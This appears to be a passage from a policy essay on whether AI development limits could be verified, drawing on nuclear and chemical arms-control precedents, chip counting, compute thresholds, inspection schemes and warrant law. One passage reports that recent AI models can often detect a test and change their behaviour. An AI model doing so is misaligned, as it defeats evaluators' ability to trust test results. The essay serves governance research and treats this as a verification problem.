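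From Beijing, the American position looks more like Baruch's than Gorbachev's. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he argues that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI." That is a reasonable aim for an American, but it would require China, which is behind, to accept limits while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. China also has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of technology, and the chip bills before Congress would reduce its access to chips further.

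Amodei argues that the advantage is worth protecting because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Baruch could have argued much the same about the American nuclear monopoly in 1946, which ended three years later when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. If the United States wants China to accept inspections, it will probably have to offer something, such as chips for monitored data centres, or wait until China has nearly caught up and has as much to fear from an unrestrained rival as the United States does. The Lowy Institute warns that without verification each side will assume the other is cheating and cheat in turn, so waiting has its own risks.

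Symmetry is easier to find among the American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors. Each worries that slowing down alone would put the other ahead, and both could accept the same evaluators on the same terms.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. In posts that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people harmed by an AI product sue its maker (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

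Critics on the left also distrust the companies, though they want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

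Sacks's objection is strongest when applied to a specific compute threshold. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, a training run of that size would cost about \$14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. A higher threshold, or one that rises over time, would address much of his complaint.

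The wider charge is weaker. A company seeking protection from competitors would usually want one lenient federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Amodei instead asks for a law that would let states go further in most areas and would not protect companies from liability just because they complied. VandeHei and Allen also report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. None of this proves that the proposals are disinterested. A slowdown could suit whichever company is ahead when it starts, and Ough suggests that voluntary evaluators might help the companies avoid legislation.

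The chemical manufacturers were self-interested too, but their support was good evidence that companies could tolerate the inspections, because the manufacturers had tried them. The equivalent test for AI is whether companies keep evaluators in place after an embarrassing report or a costly delay. There is reason to doubt that they would, because AI companies would be slowing down their main product, while chemical companies gave up nothing they sold. In 2023 OpenAI announced a unit to work on controlling superintelligent AI, and dissolved it within a year.

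The companies' consent also covers only their own premises, where they can agree to have evaluators work alongside their staff. A surveillance state would watch cloud customers and people who run downloaded models at home, and the companies can't consent on their behalf.

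## Whether advanced AI can be counted as uranium can

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on counting uranium and plutonium, which are fairly rare and give off radiation. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without several kilograms of one or the other. The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI resembles what earlier regimes controlled in the ways that matter. That depends largely on whether AI also needs something scarce that inspectors can count, and the best candidate is the specialised chip.

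### The case for counting chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) made this case early, and deliberately limited it to training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, compared the likely objections to inspecting such runs with objections that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as the nuclear safeguards states already accept, or less. No AI inspectorate exists yet, but the IAEA started small, with rules that covered only research reactors.

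Baker called the conclusion "qualified optimism." It assumes that engineers will find ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and that governments will set up a limited system early and leave room to expand it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) goes further and proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA, backed by an agreement to sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both need a scarce input and a large, expensive plant that outsiders can detect. Chips are easier to control by one measure, the number of manufacturers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies,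 all in the United States or friendly countries. Belfield thinks a register of chips could begin with reports from just six companies. It could also leave out nearly all other computers, because the top AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Large sites are also hard to hide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 29,000 chips in the hypothetical training run described earlier would use around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about \$38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So outsiders can judge the size of a Chinese site. But Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, which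 American and allied governments can't withhold.

The count also has to be accurate. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved \$3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone. If the earlier estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is roughly right, and they match the chip in the example, they could be enough for about 15 of those training runs at once. The Rokkasho plant has a similar problem, because the error in its yearly accounts is larger than the amount of plutonium in a bomb. Missing chips are less alarming than missing plutonium in one respect, because they are spread among many owners and a large run normally needs them in one place.

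### Copies, harmless uses and missing traces

Copying undermines material accounting, the core of nuclear safeguards, when it is applied to AI models. Stealing 25 kg of highly enriched uranium leaves a gap in the owner's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Copying also weakens chemical disarmament as a precedent, because OPCW inspectors can watch a stockpile burn, but nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model.

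Secrets leaked from the wartime atomic bomb project too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by researchers including Ord, who expects key AI ideas to leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb. But Soviet spies obtained only knowledge, so the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium, whereas someone who steals model weights has the finished product.

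Belfield replies that only the output of AI development is intangible. Training needs expensive equipment and a lot of energy, so inspectors should act before the model exists, much as nuclear safeguards focus on material rather than bomb assembly. This is a good answer for models that nobody has trained yet. Once a model exists, control depends on the developer's security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees.

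The older regimes also deal with dual-use goods, so the fact that the same chips do harmless work is a weak objection by itself. The difference is that inspectors can distinguish power-station fuel from bomb material with a radiation detector, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that electricity use alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published error rates for such a test. Inspectors would need some information about the work itself. Export controls are also weaker for chips, because a buyer can switch a chip from its declared use to another overnight.

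Enrichment plants shed uranium particles, and Baker concedes that AI has no obvious equivalent. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes this the main objection to an "IAEA for AI." Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent." A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a model that fails the test may still have it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, and recent models can often detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost also points out that someone testing a very advanced model might need to be as capable as the model, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face.

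This makes safeguards a poor precedent for a rule against releasing dangerous models. The objection is weaker against a cap on training runs, because inspectors can count chips and operations without knowing what the finished model can do. The IAEA can't prove that a country has no hidden bomb programme either, but its inspectors at least know that such a programme needs uranium or plutonium, and roughly how much.

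### How a fixed threshold decays

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings, so a skilled designer can use less, but for a given design it is the same today as in 1945. This has allowed the IAEA to keep the same 25 kg threshold for highly enriched uranium for decades. Centrifuges need far less electricity than the plants they replaced, which made enrichment easier to hide, but they didn't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

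AI has no such constant. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one example, reaching a certain score on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. These are the costs of running finished models, not of training them.

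Suppose a government considers a certain capability dangerous in large amounts, and requires a licence from anyone who spends more than \$1 million a year running models that have it. After two years, the same amount of work would cost

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{13^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{169} \approx 5{,}900 \text{ dollars}$$

If the government keeps the current limit, customers without a licence can buy 169 times as much of the capability as it meant to allow. If it lowers the limit to \$5,900, it has to license many small businesses. If nuclear physics changed in a similar way, inspectors would have to search for 148 grams of uranium-235 instead of 25 kg.

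The calculation assumes that the 13-fold rate continues and that benchmark scores track the dangerous capability, but neither is certain. Roodman and Bye find that the fall for any one score slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach it to 4.7-fold two years later. At that slower rate, the limit would decay 22-fold in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the average at 5- to 10-fold a year, or 25- to 100-fold over two years.

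Training costs may behave quite differently. A developer can spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run, and competition can lower prices without better methods. Researchers disagree about how fast training is getting cheaper. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests better methods might cut the compute needed to match an existing capability by a factor of 60 each year, though a commenter calls this an overestimate. The table applies several rates to the \$139 million training run from the earlier example.

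| Assumed yearly fall in training cost | Fall over two years | Cost of an equally capable run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (a cautious assumption) | 9-fold | \$15 million |
| 13-fold (if training costs fell as fast as running costs) | 169-fold | \$820,000 |
| 60-fold (the forum post's figure) | 3,600-fold | \$39,000 |

Even on the cautious assumption that the whole ninefold saving came from better methods, the cap of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall ninefold. A hundred-day run at the new limit would need only about 4.5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

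*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, using capability tests to notice when a new model matches an older one while using less compute. It notes that the European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

Supporters disagree, however, about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Baker wants it to keep covering high-risk training as methods improve, which means lowering it. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it affects only the few largest runs, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold. Raising the threshold keeps the burden on a handful of rich companies but stops covering capabilities that seemed dangerous a few years earlier, which is safe only if defences against each capability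 arrive before it becomes cheap to develop. Those capabilities stay under control if the threshold falls, but the rules then cover more and more people. Ansari also cites research finding that limits low enough to catch small dangerous systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

Better training methods could also make large data centers unnecessary. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, according to Ansari, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones. If they can, Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Belfield accepts that major advances in distributed training or more efficient methods would greatly weaken the case for an "IAEA for AI". Governments that still wanted to limit AI would then have to monitor people instead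 of chips.

A treaty could therefore arrive too late. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Chips that record their own operations are one technical aid under discussion. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. If efficiency improves threefold each year, an equally capable training run would by then need 420 to 6,600 times less compute.

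### Public models and competing companies

Some of the spread that a limit might have prevented has already happened. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. This weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, because it was meant to stop the bomb from spreading beyond five countries, while anyone can download a published model. A closer comparison is the encryption controls, which the American government largely abandoned.

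Defenders of a limit can reply that it would apply to the next generation of models, regardless of which models are already public. Belfield also argues that no open-source group could afford the largest training runs, but a company that can afford one may publish the resulting model. A worldwide cap on training would restrict what anyone could publish, at least until methods improved, but a national cap would not bind developers abroad.

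Critics of the nuclear analogy also stress that private companies lead AI development. This objection applies most to comparisons with arms control treaties such as the INF Treaty, which covered missiles that two governments owned. It applies less to the four regimes compared here. Chemical plants, exporters and banks are mostly private, and Baker points out that nuclear safeguards apply to many private energy companies. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on five to ten large firms and deny chips to any that refused oversight.

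The race between these firms is a bigger problem than private ownership. Chemical manufacturers faced no such race when they accepted inspections. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The model also suggests that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly equal, which could lead them to accept the same inspectors but might also make a race between them more dangerous if they refuse.

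### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. They cover the early development of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but argues that the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also valuable.

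That is a convincing defence of studying nuclear history, but the 43 works don't show that most experts accept the analogy. Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The argument from precedent also needs more than a source of ideas, since, as Hatz recognises, transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. Rost warns that an "IAEA for AI" that can't verify capabilities would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation." For now, the similarity is close enough for the largest training runs, which still depend on scarce chips in large buildings, but not for finished models.

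## How AI data centres and laboratories could be inspected within limits

Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would also have to find out how the owner used them. The building holds some of the owner's most valuable secrets, including model weights, training code and customers' data, and inspectors would have to avoid passing these to a competitor or a foreign government.

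Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how they might do it. Their scheme covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that declared computing is as described, and then that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing elsewhere, much as the IAEA checks correctness and completeness. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

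- security features built into AI chips, which can log what a chip does
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Each layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so a state that bypassed the chips' security features would still have to hide its power use from the meters and keep its engineers quiet.

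### One declared data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 50,000 AI chips in a country that has accepted a cap of $10^{26}$ operations per training run. Inspectors begin by counting the chips and installing cameras so that nobody can remove them unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that governments could do this immediately if they had access to the building.

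The company also keeps a log of what the chips do. In 100 days, 50,000 chips supply 120 million chip-hours, which an imaginary log might divide like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 60 million |
| Training several models below the cap | 40 million |
| Idle or under repair | 14 million |
| Unexplained | 6 million |

A run at the cap would take about 69 million chip-hours on the chips described earlier, so the unexplained time is enough for less than a tenth of one. This method, called compute accounting, has the same weakness as the yearly balance at a nuclear plant. Twelve sites with gaps of this size could together hide a whole run.

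The log might also be false. Inspectors can use power meters to check whether chips logged as idle were idle, since a busy chip draws much more electricity. To check the logged work, they choose short stretches of it at random. The company supplies the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from the start of each stretch, and a computer in a facility that both sides trust repeats the work. If the result matches the company's saved copy from the end of the stretch, allowing for small rounding differences, that part of the log is probably true.

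A few samples can be enough. To hide a forbidden run at this one site, the company would have to fake about 63 million of the 100 million chip-hours logged as work. Three random samples would all miss the fakes only about 5% of the time, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. If the company spread the run over many sites, so that only 5% of the logged work was fake, inspectors would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of hitting a fake one:

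$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

These figures assume that repeating the work always exposes a fake, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because a cheat might design code and data to pass the test. Timing is another problem, since inspectors who came every three months could arrive when a hundred-day run was nearly over. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who catch a violation after the developer has trained and copied the model can report what happened but can't give advance warning.

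The inspectors would learn how many chips the site has, how much power it uses and roughly how the company divides its computing between training models and serving customers. They wouldn't see the weights, data or code, as long as the trusted facility reported only whether each sample matched. But Daley warns that even summary figures, collected over time, could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips.

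### Looking for undeclared computing

To find undeclared computing, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and distributed training could let many small sites act as one. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Six sites of that size could together supply the 29,000 chips for the run described earlier.

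Tracking chips from the factory does little to locate those already missing, and smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands. To find these, inspectors would depend more on satellite images, intelligence and people who know about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple and ready to use, but they don't know how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer in an authoritarian state would have good reason not to report a hidden site.

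Interviews and whistleblowing come closest to monitoring individuals. Asking an engineer about a data centre is a modest intrusion, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers limits on research itself, acknowledges that governments could use verification tools for harmful ends.

### The information barrier

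Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. Measuring the radiation from an object can show whether it is a real warhead, but the full measurements would also reveal details of the design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements, keeps them hidden and shows the inspector only whether the object passes.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device for inspecting plutonium from dismantled weapons. It tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount, and it showed the inspector the results only as coloured lights.

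Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it may secretly store the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host may have rigged it to report a pass. One solution is to build several identical copies together, use one chosen at random and let the inspector take another apart. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together, but no treaty has yet used an information barrier on warheads.

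For AI, the trusted facility that re-runs samples would do the same job. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a similar scheme, with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where political obstacles are severe.

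Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if inspectors can keep asking questions. Suppose they may ask whether a training run was larger than any number they choose. Each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so if a run is known to be below $10^{26}$ operations, ten questions would narrow its size to a range about $10^{23}$ operations wide. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

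Daley wants designers to test for this kind of leak and to let the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But Daley admits nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

### Which methods are ready

In a joint Chinese and Western paper, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Most existing proposals fit one of the three fairly well.

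| Approach | Examples | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspections, audits, interviews, whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on access and honest answers |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic proofs, re-running samples | Prototypes for finished models; less ready for large training runs | Expensive, and a cheat might fool a re-run |
| Infrastructure-based | Secure chips, network taps, power sensors | Some chip features are common; most of the rest needs years of work | A determined state could probably get around today's versions |

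Proof-based methods have made the most visible recent progress. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

Proving that a model produced a given answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nobody would prove every answer at that rate, but proving a random one in a thousand would add less than 10% to the total computing. Such a proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or what the other chips in the building were doing.

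This approach has also attracted interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. FlashProve supports that claim for single answers, but a large training run is a much larger computation.

Most equipment for inspecting data centres is still at the research stage. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers discussed sensors, secure chips and cryptographic proofs at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They also need to know which rules governments care about most. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, explains that some of these tools can check only one claim, such as whether a company is running a model that passed certain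 tests.

### More access instead of better technology

Governments might be able to start inspections before the equipment is ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged that most verification methods needed years of development, but that more physical access could often replace them. Inspectors can visit and count chips that can't reliably report their location, and a temporary look at the code may help if power readings can't show whether chips are training a model.

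One of their more promising ideas needs access to the building but not to the code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A link that carries one megabyte a second can deliver roughly 250,000 words or parts of words each second, which is ample for answering customers. But chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a trillion-parameter model, a single exchange at one byte per parameter would take

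$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

A large training run normally needs many thousands of data exchanges, so a slow link would hinder it. The link would also delay anyone trying to steal the model's weights. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit on the link's speed as new training methods reduced the need for communication.

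Access like this exposes secrets. An inspector walking through the building would see how the company arranges its chips, cooling and network, and a look at the code would reveal much more. An intelligence agency might use the same building. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying, and critics in the rival state demand even more intrusive checks. Better analysis can make this worse, because it lets inspectors infer more from what they see.

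In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. They also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. Scher and Thiergart may well be right that access can make up for immature verification technology, but governments would then have to agree on how many AI inspections to allow and how to conduct them. Relying on access would still be a good exchange for ordinary people, because the secrets at risk belong mostly to companies and governments.

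### Who should inspect

A rival government would be the most suspicious inspector, but it would also gain the most from any secrets it saw. Each side would also need officials with the authority and expertise to deal with the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in AI, but concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator."

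An international body would pass fewer secrets directly to a rival. An article in Lawfare recommends the IAEA's verification methods as a model. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that China already accepts IAEA inspectors, who work alongside two Chinese agencies. But it does so voluntarily and only at selected sites, so this is weak evidence that it would let foreigners into its best AI laboratories.

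Daley suggests that the United States and China jointly run a technical office. It would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for managed access if they didn't match. That seems a sensible compromise, but the office would take time to set up, whereas private evaluators can start as soon as a company lets them in.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR: Anthropic AI Progress About 2x Faster, Evidence Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives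 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

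Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

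METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if they were improving closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The access was still valuable. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's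 early warning threshold.

Managed access at a chemical plant limits what the inspectors see, whereas METR's staff saw the evidence and the limits applied to what their readers could see. This arrangement may be good enough for an American regulator that trusts METR, particularly if a law let the regulator read the full version. China's government would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that an American company had invited in and could ask to leave.

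METR's experience also suggests that some rules would be very hard to enforce. After eleven weeks of unusually good access, it couldn't say with confidence whether progress was more or less than twice as fast as before, so a legal limit on acceleration would lead to disputes that are hard to settle. Amodei proposes a wait before a new model can help build the next one, which wouldn't require that measurement. Someone would still have to check which model the company's researchers were using, but that is closer to what FlashProve can show.

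### What California requires

California passed SB 53, the first American law of this kind, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the idea behind it is for companies to design their own safety measures and disclose evidence about them, and for government bodies to check the claims.

The law applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and is strictest for those with over \$500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

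California's SB 53 applies to a small number of companies and doesn't monitor the public. It is much weaker than the chemical weapons rules because it gives officials no routine right to enter a laboratory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that reporting by companies can't replace outside oversight. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to improve how it evaluates models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

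Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, propose verifiable, independently auditable constraints on the process of developing and deploying AI. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test or restricted access to its weights, even if nobody can measure everything the model can do. But a company could follow every required step and still release a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that inspectors might perfectly verify compliance with technical rules without making anyone safer.

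### When inspectors would need a warrant

A future American law could give inspectors the right to enter AI sites. If an owner refused, the inspectors would probably need an administrative warrant, as they do at chemical plants, unless the courts considered AI a closely regulated industry.

AI is probably not yet a "closely regulated" industry, the category of business that US officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant. The Supreme Court refused to put hotels in that category in 2015, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. AI companies would struggle to make that argument, since some of their own leaders have warned of catastrophe. But the Court also looked for a history of extensive government supervision, which AI lacks.

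SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. At the federal level, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order and a bipartisan draft bill. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists voluntary commitments and partnerships for testing models before release. These measures fall far short of the rules for mines or gun dealers. Even in a closely regulated industry, a law that allows warrantless searches must limit their time, place and scope.

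Counting chips resembles an ordinary regulatory inspection, so a judge could probably approve it on neutral criteria. Permanent sensors and network taps fit the usual rules less easily, because a warrant normally covers a temporary visit. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring electronic recorders in lorries, relying on the long history of trucking regulation. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring satellite trackers on charter fishing boats, mainly on other grounds, but said the rule raised serious Fourth Amendment concerns.

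Code, training data and weights would probably get more protection than chip counts, as they would under reporting rules for cloud companies. A cloud company could let inspectors into its building, but it probably couldn't consent to a search of its customers' files. Employees could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, companies could also seek compensation if the government promised to protect their trade secrets and then disclosed them.

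An information barrier would help with some of these problems. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only whether the car contains something illegal. A device that shows only whether a company broke the cap is similar. But the Court has held that police conduct a search when they attach a tracker to a suspect's car or bring a drug dog onto a porch to investigate a home. The government would probably still need consent or a warrant to install the device, even if the device revealed almost nothing.

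## Whether controls on AI would widen into general surveillance

Warrants and information barriers can limit what inspectors learn inside a data centre, but that only helps while data centres are what a government needs to inspect. The last premise of the argument from precedent is that controls on AI would stay within bounds like those on uranium or toxic chemicals. The usual case against it has four steps:

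1. A dangerous AI capability gets cheaper every year.
2. Eventually, ordinary people own hardware that can provide it.
3. Watching a few large data centres then no longer keeps it out of dangerous hands.
4. A government that still wants to prevent misuse has to watch people.

The falling costs described earlier support the first two steps. On the third, *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that oversight of compute becomes more important as small models improve, but must also reach scattered users who care about their privacy. The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that the government can't control anything else or limit the damage.

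### Bostrom's universal monitoring

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to its end. He starts from the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is hard to make. He then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities would burn, and informant networks, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring would follow.

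Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states become far better at stopping individuals from doing serious harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

Bostrom doesn't think punishment or persuasion would be enough. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the consequences, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the rest could often still do the damage.

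Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If each person's monitoring cost \$140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The system would monitor ordinary people continuously and without suspicion, so it meets the earlier definition of dystopia unless someone holds the officers to account. Bostrom imagines software and other people watching the officers closely.

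He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against dangers he mentions but doesn't assess, such as helping despots put down rebellions. He would start with narrow measures, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and leaving made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies.

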